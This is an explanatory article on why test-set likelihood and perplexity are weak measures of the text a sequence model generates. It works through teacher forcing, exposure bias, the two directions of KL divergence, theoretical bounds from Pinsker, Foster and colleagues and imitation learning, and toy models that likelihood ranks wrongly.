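# Why test-set likelihood is a weak measure of how well a sequence model generates

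## How sequence models are trained, scored and used

A sequence model is a program that assigns probabilities to sequences, such as sentences, computer code or strings of speech sounds. Large language models, the best-known kind, work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of roughly ten thousand to a hundred thousand entries. At each step, they assign every entry a probability of being the next token. Developers train a model on real text by adjusting its parameters so that it gives more probability to the tokens that came next. They then score it by how much probability it gives to each next token in text they kept out of training. Users instead supply an opening, and the model writes the rest, adding each token it produces to the input for the next one. Researchers have disagreed for more than a decade about how well this score indicates the quality of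 the text a model writes.

### A score for four tokens

The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. Suppose the test text is "The ferry left early", and a model gives its four tokens the following invented probabilities.

| Real preceding tokens | Real next token | Model's probability | Minus its logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
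| (start of text) | The | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| The | ferry | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| The ferry | left | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| The ferry left | early | 0.05 | 3.00 |

The product is 0.0001. Products like this soon become too small to handle, so people add logarithms instead. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the sentence is 9.21 in natural logarithms, or 2.30 per token, and lower is better. Perplexity is the exponential of the per-token NLL, here exp(2.30) = 10. This means that on average the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among ten equally likely tokens, which is also how *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) explains perplexity.

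Whether a perplexity of 10 is good depends on the task. *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues, 2015) reports perplexities of about 7 for writing image captions and 1.1 for turning sentences into parse trees, where there is nearly always one right answer. Under standard assumptions, no model of ordinary language can get below exp(h), where h is the language's entropy rate, its average unpredictability per token.

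Maximum likelihood training means choosing the parameters that give the training text the lowest NLL. Because of the logarithm, a few badly predicted tokens dominate the sum. For example, "ferry" alone accounts for over 40% of the 9.21. If the model had given "early" a probability of zero, the NLL would be infinite, no matter how good its other three predictions were.

### The same model, left to write

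Every row of the table starts from the real text. The model gave "ferry" only a 2% chance, but the scorer still supplies "The ferry" as the prefix for the third prediction. This practice is called teacher forcing, and it predates current language models. Williams and Zipser (1989), in *A Learning Algorithm for Continually Running Fully Recurrent Neural Networks*, used the term for replacing a network's own output with the correct value in later computation. They described the trick as already common, and Pearlmutter (1988) had listed it among the possible elaborations of a training method for recurrent networks. These networks process a sequence step by step and carry an internal state forward.

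Teacher forcing lets a transformer (the architecture behind current language models) compute its predictions for every position in one parallel pass, because the whole text is known in advance. Generation can't be done in one pass, since the model needs each token before it can predict the next. Aboulalaâ calls the single-pass computation the practical reason that transformers scale.

When the example model generates its own text, it might draw "The" and then "first", to which it had given a probability of, say, 0.03. The prefix is now "The first", which does not occur in the test sentence, so the last two rows of the table no longer apply. The model may continue sensibly, or it may write "first" again, give a third "first" a probability of 0.9, and keep repeating the word to the end of the page. Its perplexity on the test sentence is 10 in both cases. Its behaviour after "The first first"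 could change completely without affecting the test score, provided that no test sentence starts with that prefix.

The score is still exactly linked to generation by ancestral sampling, in which the model draws each token from its own unaltered probabilities. On average, the model will open with "The ferry left early" once in ten thousand attempts, which is the product from the table. Teacher-forced likelihood therefore correctly measures how often the model would produce the real text when sampled this way. For the other 9,999 attempts, it gives only the total probability of all other openings, not what they would be.

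Few deployed systems use ancestral sampling unaltered, and here the second gap opens. A model's output at each step is a list of probabilities. Turning it into a token takes a separate decoding rule, which has no part in the score:

- Greedy decoding always takes the likeliest token. Beam search keeps several of the likeliest partial sequences and extends each, looking for a sequence that is probable as a whole.
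- A temperature setting raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales. Values of T below 1 favour tokens that were already likely.
- Top-k sampling draws only from the k likeliest tokens, and top-p (nucleus) sampling from the smallest set whose probabilities add up to p.

Aboulalaâ illustrates the reason for trimming by supposing that 3% of the probability at each step lies on implausible tokens. Over 500 tokens, the chance of drawing at least one of them is then 1 − 0.97^500, which is practically 1. The 3% is an illustrative figure, and the argument holds only if one odd token spoils what follows. In line with this argument, the norm in conversational systems as of 2026 is sampling with a temperature and a top-p cut. DeepSeek, one of the few developers to document its settings, reports a temperature of 0.6 and p = 0.95.

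So the text that readers see usually comes from a trimmed distribution, while the published perplexity is computed from the full one. *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021) describes this mismatch. Scoring the trimmed distribution instead would not work, because any test token outside the kept set has probability zero, which makes the NLL infinite. With greedy decoding, this would happen on nearly every sentence in a test set.

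*Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026) describes both pretraining on a large corpus and supervised fine-tuning on example answers as teacher-forced, so the model's own output never enters the loss. Many developers then add reinforcement learning, which trains the model on complete answers it has written itself, each scored by a reward. Amo Alonso and Pavone, who come from control engineering, compare teacher forcing with fitting a model of a machine to data collected without feedback and then using the fitted model inside a feedback loop. Engineers have long known that such a model can look accurate on its one-step predictions and be arbitrarily poor in the operating conditions that matter for the loop.

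### Exposure bias

In June 2015, Bengio and colleagues, then at Google, described the problem in its modern form. An early mistake in a generated sequence is fed back in as input, and it may put the network into a state it never reached in training, where another mistake is more likely. A few months later, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) named this mismatch exposure bias in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, published the following year. They defined it as the result of training a model only on real data and never on its own predictions. They traced the remedy of training a model on its own predictions to work by Daumé and colleagues in 2009, and a similar idea to later research on imitation learning, in which a program learns to act by copying an expert.

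People now use "exposure bias" to mean either the mismatch between the data prefixes used in training and the model's own prefixes used in generation, or the loss of quality that this mismatch may cause. Pure teacher forcing guarantees the mismatch. How much it lowers quality is an empirical question that researchers still disagree about.

Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, write the mismatch as two sums. For any prefix, let the per-step error be the average log-ratio between the true probability of the next token and the model's. Then

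- teacher-forced loss = the sum over steps of the per-step error, averaged over data prefixes;
- generation loss = the sum over steps of the per-step error, averaged over model prefixes.

Both lines use the same per-step error function and differ only in their prefixes. Test-set perplexity reflects the first sum, so it captures the average error on real contexts but not any error that builds up when the model generates its own contexts. The second sum is much harder to measure because it requires the true distribution of next tokens after prefixes that perhaps no person ever wrote.

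The first remedy at Google was scheduled sampling. At each position in training, the network receives the real previous token with probability ε and otherwise a token it has just predicted, and ε falls as training goes on. On a standard image-captioning set, the method raised BLEU-4, a measure of how many runs of up to four words a caption shares with human ones, from 28.8 to 30.6, and Bengio and colleagues won the 2015 captioning challenge with it. In control experiments, using random words in place of the model's predictions gave 29.2, so part of the gain may have come from noisy input of any kind. Training on the model's own tokens throughout gave 11.2. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training to limit overfitting, improved the log-likelihood but lowered BLEU-4 to 28.1, a small, early example of the test score improving while the output got worse.

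Ranzato and colleagues pointed out that in scheduled sampling, the target at each step is the next word of the real sentence, whatever the model has generated so far. If the reference is "I took a long walk" and the model has generated "I took a walk", training pushes it to produce "walk" again.

Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, proved this for sequences of two symbols. When the model generates the first symbol itself, the real second symbol is independent of it, so the model's best prediction is the overall frequency of second symbols. As ε falls to zero, the optimal model comes to treat the two symbols as independent. The method therefore fails to recover the true distribution even with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model. It had still won a competition, and Huszár speculated that this was because training had stopped before it converged.

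### Two directions of error

Huszár also offered a second explanation for the bad samples, which applies to image models as much as to text models. It attributes them to the training objective rather than to the unfamiliar prefixes involved in exposure bias, because likelihood does not measure whether samples look real.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two distributions are, here the distribution P of real data and the model's distribution Q. The forward KL is the average of log(P(x)/Q(x)) over real data, and the reverse KL is the average of log(Q(x)/P(x)) over the model's output. Both are zero when P and Q are identical and positive otherwise. The average NLL on real data equals the forward KL plus the entropy of P. That entropy does not depend on the model, so maximum likelihood training minimises the forward KL.

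The two directions of KL favour different models under misspecification, when no setting of the model's parameters reproduces P exactly. Aboulalaâ takes misspecification to be the general situation for language models. For example, if half of the real data comes from a bell curve centred at −4 and half from one centred at +4, each with standard deviation 1, the model might be a single bell curve. The forward KL is then lowest for a broad curve that matches the mean and variance of all the data, centred at 0 with a standard deviation of about 4.1. The reverse KL is lowest for a narrow curve that almost exactly matches one of the two peaks.

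| Model | Average NLL on real data | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Samples between −2 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad curve at 0 | 2.84 | 0.72 | 2.10 | 37% |
| Narrow curve at +4 | 17.42 | 15.31 | 0.69 | 2% |

Only 2% of the real data lie between −2 and 2, yet the broad model puts 37% of its samples there. It still has a much higher likelihood than the narrow model, whose samples look fine on their own but never resemble half of the data. The real points from that missing half each add about 33 units to the narrow model's NLL on average. The broad model has better coverage, which is the share of the real variety that a model can produce, while the narrow model has better precision, which is the share of its output that is good.

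Ordinary maximum likelihood is mass-covering. It severely penalizes a model for giving real text almost no probability, but penalizes probability on bad text only indirectly, because probabilities must sum to 1 and any probability given to nonsense is taken from real sequences. Minka (2005), in *Divergence measures and message passing*, calls the forward direction of the KL divergence inclusive and the reverse direction exclusive. The reverse direction is also called mode-seeking, where a mode is a peak of the distribution.

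Several other procedures are also mode-seeking, or lean that way. In reinforcement learning, Aboulalaâ gives the usual objective as the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference model, both averaged over the model's own outputs. The optimum is the reference distribution multiplied by exp(reward/β) and rescaled, and maximizing the objective is equivalent to minimizing the reverse KL to that optimum. Adversarial training, in which a generator learns to fool a second network that tells samples from real data, falls between forward and reverse KL, and in Huszár's account behaves more like reverse KL. Reweighted likelihood can also lean towards mode-seeking if the weights shrink for examples that the model already gives little probability. Decoding a maximum-likelihood model at low temperature has a similar effect, because it moves probability towards the peaks after training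 has ended. When a language model writes bland, repetitive text under greedy decoding, the mode-seeking comes from the decoder.

Huszár's argument for the reverse direction assumes that a sample looks wrong to the extent that it surprises an observer who has learned the real distribution P. A model's samples are then good if their average log P(x) is high. This criterion alone would favor a model that always produced the single most probable sentence, so Huszár added the entropy of the output, which measures its variety. Maximizing the sum of the two terms is equivalent to minimizing the reverse KL. The reverse KL is a poor training objective because it requires the value of P at points where there is no data. Huszár proposed a family of intermediate objectives that adversarial training could approximate.

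The paper states the mismatch between likelihood and sample quality clearly and early. It supports this with an argument and a two-dimensional illustration but no measurements on text, and Huszár acknowledged that nobody yet knew how to apply adversarial training to discrete data such as words. The size of the problem depends on how badly misspecified the model is. Both divergences have their minimum at Q = P, so the choice between them would matter little for a sufficiently good model.

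In the same month, *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) observed that a model can have poor likelihood but excellent samples, or the reverse. Two separate questions remain about the models people actually build: does a low NLL show that a model's samples are good, and does a high NLL show that they are bad?

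## What theorems say about likelihood and generated sequences

Ancestral sampling draws texts exactly from the model's own distribution Q. Their quality depends on how Q differs from P, the distribution of real text. The NLL gives some information about that difference, and a short derivation shows how much.

### From a test score to a distance

For any sequence x of H tokens, where H is the horizon (the length of the generated text), −log Q(x) = −log P(x) + log(P(x)/Q(x)). Averaged over real sequences, the left side is the expected NLL, and the two terms on the right are the entropy of P and the forward KL. P(x) and Q(x) are both products of next-token probabilities, so the log-ratio is a sum of H log-ratios, one per token. The forward KL is therefore a sum over positions, where each term is the KL between the true and modelled next-token distributions, averaged over data prefixes.

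This sum is the teacher-forced loss of Arora and colleagues. It is computed without prefixes generated by the model, yet it equals a divergence between real text and the model's complete free-running output. The test score is therefore related to generation, and the remaining question is how closely.

One obstacle is that nobody knows the entropy of P. It is the same for two models tested on the same text, so the difference between their NLLs equals the difference between their KLs, and the model with the lower NLL is closer to the data in forward KL. But each model's own KL remains unknown. A per-token NLL of 2.30 could come from a perfect model of a language with that entropy rate or from a poor model of a more predictable one. Developers can estimate the entropy by fitting a curve to the loss of ever larger models and extrapolating to its floor. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language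 Models* (Majumdar, 2026) identifies this floor with the uncertainty about the output that remains once the input is known. But an error of 0.01 nats per token in the floor would be enough to invalidate the calculation that follows.

If the KL were known, Pinsker's inequality would turn it into a guarantee about samples. The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event, such as "the text contradicts itself". By Pinsker's inequality, this distance is at most the square root of half the KL, measured in nats. For any way of scoring outputs between 0 and 1, the average scores of real text and the model's text differ by at most this distance, an interpretation that Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) use throughout *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*. If the distance is 0.05 and 90%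 of real programs pass their tests, at least 85% of the model's programs pass.

A model with a KL of 0.01 nats per token is very good by ordinary standards, with a perplexity 1% above the lowest possible. For such a model, the table shows Pinsker's bound at different lengths, next to the true distance in two invented cases.

| Tokens | Total KL (nats) | Pinsker's bound | True distance, error spread evenly | True distance, all error on 1% of texts |
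|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| 200 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 2.24 | 0.97 | 0.01 |

At 1,000 tokens the bound is 2.24, which gives no information because total variation distance never exceeds 1. For the bound to guarantee a distance of at most 0.1 at that length, the KL divergence would have to be at most 0.02 nats for the entire text, or 0.00002 nats per token.

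Samples can be good even when the bound is vacuous. The fourth and last columns describe models with the same NLL. The fourth assumes many small independent errors, which make the model's texts almost perfectly distinguishable from real ones at 1,000 tokens. The last assumes that the model matches real text on 99 documents in 100 and has one extra nat of loss per token on the remaining one. Its samples are practically perfect, except that they never resemble that remaining document.

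Even a distance of 0.97 may be harmless. It means that some test could tell the two kinds of text apart, but that test might only count commas. If the score that matters is whether a reader finds the text coherent, the loss could be far smaller than the distance allows.

### When the candidates include the truth

Pinsker's inequality starts from a KL that is already given. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) asked instead what maximum likelihood training achieves. Their result is the strongest theoretical case for likelihood. In the form in which Rohatgi and colleagues restate it, the learner chooses from a set Π of candidate models, and the true distribution is one of them. The learner takes the candidate with the lowest NLL on n independent training sequences. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

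squared Hellinger distance between the chosen model and the truth ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ) / n.

|Π| is the number of candidates, and δ is the chance, fixed in advance, that the guarantee fails. The squared Hellinger distance is the sum over all sequences x of (√P(x) − √Q(x))², which ranges from 0 to 2. Its square root is at least as large as the total variation distance, so it also limits how much any score between 0 and 1 can drop. The horizon H does not appear in the bound.

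To prove the bound, let Q be a candidate at squared Hellinger distance h² from the true distribution P. Expanding the square in the definition of the distance shows that √(Q(x)/P(x)) has an average of 1 − h²/2 over real sequences. The product of these square roots over n independent real sequences therefore has an average of (1 − h²/2)^n, which is at most exp(−nh²/2). Q's likelihood on the training data is at least as high as P's only if this product is at least 1. A non-negative quantity with average m is at least 1 with probability at most m, so this happens with probability at most exp(−nh²/2). The probability that it happens for any candidate at distance h or further is at most |Π| exp(−nh²/2). Setting this equal to δ and solving for h² gives the bound. Each x is a complete sequence, so the argument does not depend on sequence length.

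If Π holds 2^1000 candidates, the number that 1,000 yes-or-no parameters can produce, then with a million training sequences and δ = 0.01 the squared distance is at most 0.0014 and the distance at most 0.037. The average of any score between 0 and 1 can therefore drop by at most 0.037, whether the texts are ten tokens long or ten thousand.

For a large language model, the same calculation requires too much data to give a useful guarantee. With eight billion 16-bit parameters, log |Π| is about 89 billion, and the bound on the squared distance would reach 0.01 only after about 18 trillion training sequences. Counting parameter settings is a crude way to measure a network's flexibility, and versions of the theorem for infinite classes use finer measures. Still, the theorem is better evidence about how error scales with length than about how much error a given model has.

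It also requires that the flexibility of the class not grow much with sequence length. Sharing parameters across positions, as a transformer does, helps. If a model had separate parameters for each position, log |Π| would grow in proportion to H, and the dependence on length would return.

The theorem is about a training procedure and gives no guarantee based on a test score. A developer cannot tell from a test NLL of 2.30 whether the true distribution was among the candidates or whether training found the best one.

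### Arguments that errors must compound

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued the opposite in a well-known post whose wording is preserved on a Japanese wiki page, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* ("Autoregressive LLMs always make mistakes"). He argued that if each generated token has probability e of leaving the tree of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n, which is about 0.37 for 100 tokens at e = 1%. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) uses this formula to calculate that the chance of a correct answer halves about every 70 tokens at e = 1% and about every 700 tokens at e = 0.1%.

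LeCun concluded that training could shrink e but never remove the problem. He conceded in a 2024 interview that independence between errors is a strong assumption, as Sawtell-Rickson (2025) notes in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*. He still held his view in September 2025, when he told a New York University seminar that autoregressive language models "are doomed", according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

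The quantity e is not a likelihood. In the ferry example, a model that gives "ferry" a 2% chance is not making an error 98% of the time, since many other words would have been fine. But the two are connected. Suppose we sort all possible sequences into correct and incorrect, counting every real text in P as correct. Real text then has probability 1 of being correct, and the model has some probability q of generating a correct sequence, so the KL between the merged distributions is −log q. Merging outcomes never raises a KL, so −log q is at most the KL for whole sequences, and q is at least exp(−KL).

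With 0.01 nats per token and 1,000 tokens, this floor is exp(−10), or 0.000045. LeCun's formula with e = 1% and 1,000 tokens gives almost the same number, 0.000043. His curve is therefore the worst outcome that a given KL permits. A model reaches it when its divergence from real text comes entirely from giving probability to wrong answers, as with a model that writes real text once in a hundred attempts and noise otherwise. Harmless differences, such as writing "large" where people write "big", also add to the KL, and a model whose KL comes mostly from these does far better than the floor.

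Miranda lists the assumptions behind the formula: e is the same at every position, errors are independent, and no error is ever repaired. Independence matters less than the other two. If e is the chance of leaving the tree given that the text is still inside it, the product form follows from the rules of conditional probability without independence, though e must still be constant.

Whether a model can recover from an error depends on what counts as correct. A false line makes a proof wrong whatever follows it, but a worked answer that reads "that gives 14; no, I forgot to carry, it is 24" ends correctly. In the comments under the forum post *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, one participant argued that such inner monologue refutes LeCun outright, since the probability of error goes up and then comes down again. Another replied that this refutes the claim about factual mistakes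 but not a stronger claim, that a long sampled text becomes exponentially less probable under the true distribution than typical real text of the same length.

That stronger claim follows whenever the model differs from real text by a fixed amount per token and its output is at least as varied as real text. A repetitive model violates the second condition, because the sentence it repeats may be very probable. The post's author accepted the exponential factor but argued that it doesn't matter much, because nearly any two distributions over long sequences separate in this way, and readers care about whether each step makes sense given the ones before. The same argument applies to the 0.97 in the table above.

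Miranda proposes a model with two states, on track and off track, and some chance of moving back. If a text goes off track with probability 1% per token and returns with probability 10%, the chance that it is on track levels off at about 91% as the text gets longer. The obvious setting for a test is a task with a strict checker, such as a program that verifies each step of a formal proof and lets the model try again. Miranda suggests fitting both curves to success rates at different lengths.

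*Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) disputes the assumption that errors are independent and spread evenly. It divides tokens into a few key tokens, which depend on distant context or on facts, and a majority that are largely determined by grammar and the surrounding text. If k of the n tokens are key tokens, the chance of a correct text is about (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n−k), where e_key is the error rate on key tokens and e_non is the much lower rate on the others.

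However, concentrating errors on a few key tokens does not by itself make long texts more likely to be correct. For a 1,000-token text with an average error rate of 1%, the chance that the whole text is correct is 0.000043 if the errors are spread evenly. It is slightly lower, 0.000031, if 90 key tokens have a 10% error rate each and the rest have 0.1%. The chance improves only under the further hypothesis that k, the number of key tokens, grows more slowly than n, the length of the text. With 32 key tokens (roughly the square root of 1,000) at the same 10% error rate and negligible error elsewhere, the chance is 0.03. If a task never has more than 20 key tokens, it is at least 0.12 at every length. But the main measurement that Arbuzov and colleagues cite is that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend on distant context. A fixed percentage means that k grows in proportion to n, so the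 chance does not improve. They describe their model as a synthesis and acknowledge that nobody has measured its quantities together on one benchmark.

Their point about dependence between errors is stronger. They argue that a mistake on a key token tends to commit the model to a wrong premise, from which it continues fluently and consistently, so errors cluster. Suppose that 1% of tokens are wrong but the mistakes come in runs of 50. A new run then starts about once in 5,000 tokens, and a text of 1,000 tokens has a probability of about 0.82 of containing no errors. The average error rate per token therefore cannot predict the share of flawless texts unless one also knows how the errors cluster.

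Majumdar gives a reason to expect errors to accumulate differently on different tasks. He measures how strongly the tokens at each pair of positions in the output depend on one another. He proves an upper bound on the error that accumulates during generation when this dependence is only short-range, which he takes to be typical of structured output such as code. He proves a lower bound when the dependence is dense and long-range, which he associates with free-form writing. An ideal verifier that occasionally checks and repairs the text reduces the accumulated error.

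### A quadratic bound from imitation learning

An older and more careful argument comes from imitation learning. A language model trained by teacher forcing is like a program that learns to drive by copying an expert. Human writers are the expert, and the text so far is the situation on the road. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the total loss from the learner's mistakes can grow with the square of the length of the task.

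Suppose the learner disagrees with the expert with probability ε per step, measured in situations that the expert reaches, and that each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1. Over H steps, the learner's total penalty exceeds the expert's by at most H²ε. The bound is quadratic in H because the first mistake can happen at any of the H steps, and every later step may then go wrong too, since the learner may be in situations that no demonstration covered.

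Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that this growth occurs in some problems. They cite a sequence-prediction example from Kääriäinen (2006), with a formula for the expected number of mistakes. The example is a chain of two-valued outputs in which each output depends on the one before, so a slip makes every later output wrong until a second slip corrects it. With a slip probability of ε = 0.01 and 100 steps, a learner makes one mistake on average if it receives the correct previous output at each step, but about 28.7 if it runs on its own outputs.

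The bound no longer grows with the square of H if mistakes are easy to undo. When a single wrong action can add at most u to the total cost, because the expert could get back on course from there, Ross and colleagues prove that the excess cost is at most uHε. In this bound, ε is the error rate in situations that the learner itself reaches, which a teacher-forced score does not measure. Their algorithm, DAgger, trains the learner on those situations by letting it act, asking the expert what it would have done in each one, and adding the answers to the training data. The equivalent for a language model would be people correcting the continuations that the model writes, and a commenter in the forum discussion guessed that this would take many times more text than the internet holds.

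The quadratic bound and the theorem of Foster, Block and Misra are consistent because they hold different things fixed. The quadratic bound keeps ε constant while H grows. The theorem keeps the number of training sequences constant, and longer sequences contain more evidence about a shared set of parameters, so ε shrinks as H grows. In the two-valued chain, the squared Hellinger distance between the learner and the truth is about Hε when Hε is small, so the theorem implies that ε is below roughly 2 log(|Π|/δ)/(nH). The factor of H in the denominator cancels one factor of H in H²ε. The total number of mistakes can still grow in proportion to H, but a score between 0 and 1 for the whole sequence does not get worse.

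Foster, Block and Misra showed that guarantees for the logarithmic loss worsen less with sequence length than those for standard alternatives such as squared error or counting mistakes, even when the model class contains the true distribution. Their theorem therefore supports maximum likelihood specifically, rather than next-token prediction with any loss.

### When no candidate is exactly right

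The proof of the horizon-free theorem used the fact that the selected model's NLL was no higher than the true distribution's. Under misspecification, the true distribution is not among the candidates, and the candidate with the lowest NLL is only the one with the smallest forward KL. Its samples need not be the closest to real text.

*Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a very small example. Each sequence is a context, which acts as a prompt, followed by H tokens, each 0 or 1. In a rare context, which has probability 1/H, the real tokens are all 1. In the common context, they are fair coin flips. The model has a single parameter θ between 0 and 1, and gives the token 1 a probability of σ(θ) in the rare context and σ(θ/√H) in the common one, where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). With θ = 0, every token is a coin flip. Raising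 θ makes 1 more likely in both contexts, but much more so in the rare one, and no value of θ is right in both.

At H = 100, the rare context comes up once in a hundred sequences, and the two ends of the range compare as follows.

| | Truth | θ = 0 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of 1s, common context | 50% | 50% | 52.5% |
| Share of 1s, rare context | 100% | 50% | 73% |
| NLL per sequence, common context | 69.31 | 69.31 | 69.44 |
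| NLL per sequence, rare context | 0 | 69.31 | 31.33 |
| Average NLL per sequence | 68.62 | 69.31 | 69.06 |
| Total variation distance from truth | 0 | 0.01 | about 0.2 |

Over the whole range of θ, likelihood is highest at θ = 1. Raising θ from 0 to 1 adds 0.12 nats per sequence to the loss in the common context, after weighting by its 99% share, and removes 0.38 nats in the rare one. But the total variation distance is smaller at θ = 0, where the samples are exactly right 99% of the time. At θ = 1, common sequences have slightly too many 1s, which over 100 tokens adds up to a distance of about 0.2.

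The sacrifice does not lead to correct output in the rare context either. The model with θ = 1 writes a hundred 1s in a row with a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. Most of its likelihood advantage comes from giving less extremely low probabilities to sequences that it will practically never produce. Still, a user who wanted as many 1s as possible in the rare context would prefer 73% to 50%. Total variation distance gives no credit for a near miss, and it limits the importance of the rare context to its 1% share, while a logarithmic loss has no such limit.

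The NLLs in the example are exact averages, as if the test set were infinite, so the problem doesn't come from a shortage of data. Exposure bias doesn't contribute either, because each token depends only on the context and not on earlier tokens, so replacing a data prefix with a model prefix would change nothing. The problem also persists in longer sequences. At 10,000 tokens, with the rare context now appearing in one sequence in 10,000, the distance for θ = 0 falls to 0.0001, but maximum likelihood still selects θ = 1, whose distance stays at about 0.2.

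Rohatgi and colleagues had described this kind of failure in general terms the year before. They compare the learned model's squared Hellinger distance from the true distribution with the smallest that any candidate achieves, and call the worst-case ratio the approximation factor. For maximum likelihood, this factor can be of order H, the sequence length. For example, with 1,000-token sequences, there are classes in which the best candidate has a squared distance of 0.001 but maximum likelihood selects one whose squared distance is of order 1, the largest order possible. They also prove that the factor is not much larger than order H if no candidate gives a token a vastly smaller probability than the true distribution does. Without that condition, the factor can be infinite.

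The data contain enough information to do better, since a statistical procedure called the ρ-estimator has an approximation factor that does not grow with H. It compares candidates in pairs by their likelihood ratios on whole sequences, as maximum likelihood implicitly does, but first passes each ratio through a function that stays between −1 and 1. A single sequence on which a candidate does terribly then contributes at most 1 to the comparison, instead of dozens of nats. In the example above, this would stop the rare context from dominating. However, the procedure must search over all candidates and, for each of them, over all rivals, which is impractical for a neural network.

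Fixes to next-token prediction that need less computation have a theoretical limit. Rohatgi and colleagues consider every method that builds its model one position at a time, which includes any objective that sums losses over tokens when positions do not share parameters. Even if such a method knows the true distribution of every token up to the current one, there are cases in which its error is of order H times the best achievable, where H is the sequence length. This is a weak warning about practice because the best achievable squared distance in their construction is 2^(−H), or about 10^(−30) at 100 tokens, and a hundred times that is still negligible. They acknowledge this weakness and leave a stronger construction as an open problem.

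Jiang and colleagues determined how much of the factor H is unavoidable for an efficient learner that must return a member of the class. They study sequences of 0s and 1s and models that weight d fixed features, with one parameter per feature. Their algorithm runs in polynomial time and achieves an approximation factor on the order of the smaller of d and √H. It gives less weight to training sequences that would change the parameters too much, so that a few badly fitting ones cannot dominate.

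The square root comes from balancing two errors. Let α be the probability of sequences that the best candidate cannot explain. The algorithm mostly follows the reweighted data but keeps a fraction τ of the ordinary likelihood gradient, which it needs to make progress. The unexplained sequences contribute an error of about α/τ through the reweighted part and τHα through the ordinary part. These errors are equal at τ = 1/√H, where each is √H × α.

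Jiang and colleagues also prove that no efficient algorithm of this kind can improve on √H in general, unless fast randomised algorithms exist for every problem in NP, which most computer scientists consider very unlikely. The proof turns a known hard problem about labelling the vertices of a graph into a learning problem. Its hard cases need many parameters, so a learner with few parameters may do better. The limit also does not apply to a learner that can return something outside the model class. Jiang and colleagues note that a generator without that restriction could match their hard cases by reading one bit of the context. Developers can also go outside the class by making the model larger.

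All these factors of H and √H are worst cases. They come from distributions and model classes that theorists constructed to make learning go wrong, not from measurements of deployed models. We don't know how far a large transformer is from the true distribution. We also don't know whether the gap comes from rare contexts, as in the single-parameter example, or from places where likelihood and sample quality would agree.

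## Constructed models that likelihood ranks wrongly

Researchers have built several toy models whose output is plainly good or plainly bad, but whose test-set likelihood does not reflect the quality of that output.

### Noise 99% of the time

*A note on the evaluation of generative models* takes its simplest example from van den Oord and Dambre (2015), a mixture of a good model p and a model q that produces only noise. The mixture draws each sequence from p with probability 1% and from q otherwise, so 99% of its samples are noise. It gives a real sequence x the probability 0.01p(x) + 0.99q(x), which is at least 0.01p(x), so its NLL is at most ln 100, or 4.61 nats, above p's. That limit applies to the whole sequence, whatever its length. Over 1,000 tokens it comes to 0.0046 nats per token, which would raise a perplexity of 10 to 10.05.

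The original argument was about images, but it carries over to text if we write the mixture as a next-token predictor. At each position the model averages the predictions of p and q, weighting each in proportion to its share of the mixture times the probability it gave the tokens so far. After a prefix x, the weight on p is σ(ln p(x) − ln q(x) − ln 99), where σ is the logistic function from the rare-context example. Suppose q picks tokens uniformly from a vocabulary of 50,000 and p gives every real token a probability of 10%.

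| Real token | Weight on p beforehand | Loss of p | Loss of the mixture | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1% | 2.30 | 6.89 | 4.59 |
| 2nd | 98.1% | 2.30 | 2.32 | 0.02 |
| 3rd | 99.9996% | 2.30 | 2.30 | 0.000004 |

A real token is 5,000 times as probable under p as under q, so a single one moves almost all of the mixture's weight to p. From the third token on, the mixture's teacher-forced predictions are practically those of p. In free-running generation, the mixture draws the first token from q 99 times in 100. A random token is usually far less probable under p than under q, so the weight on p then shrinks towards zero and the noise continues. If p is the true distribution, the mixture's 1% share of good text is the lowest that a KL of 4.61 nats allows, by the exp(−KL) floor derived earlier.

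*Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) describes averaging over models as a basic technique for doing well under logarithmic loss, since the total extra loss is at most the logarithm of 1 over the best component's starting weight. *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* (2013) traces a related guarantee to Solomonoff (1978). If one component is the true distribution, the expected total KL stays below the same limit even for infinite sequences, so the gap per token must go to zero. Adding many bad components to a mixture with one good component therefore raises its total loss by a bounded amount, however long the sequence, but samples from the mixture come from the bad components in proportion to their starting weights.

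If a user prompts the mixture with twenty real tokens, the weight on q is negligible before the model generates anything, and the continuation comes from p. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* argues similarly that the image version would still classify pictures or fill in missing pixels about as well as p does. The mixture fails only when it has to generate without a prompt, which few users ask of a language model.

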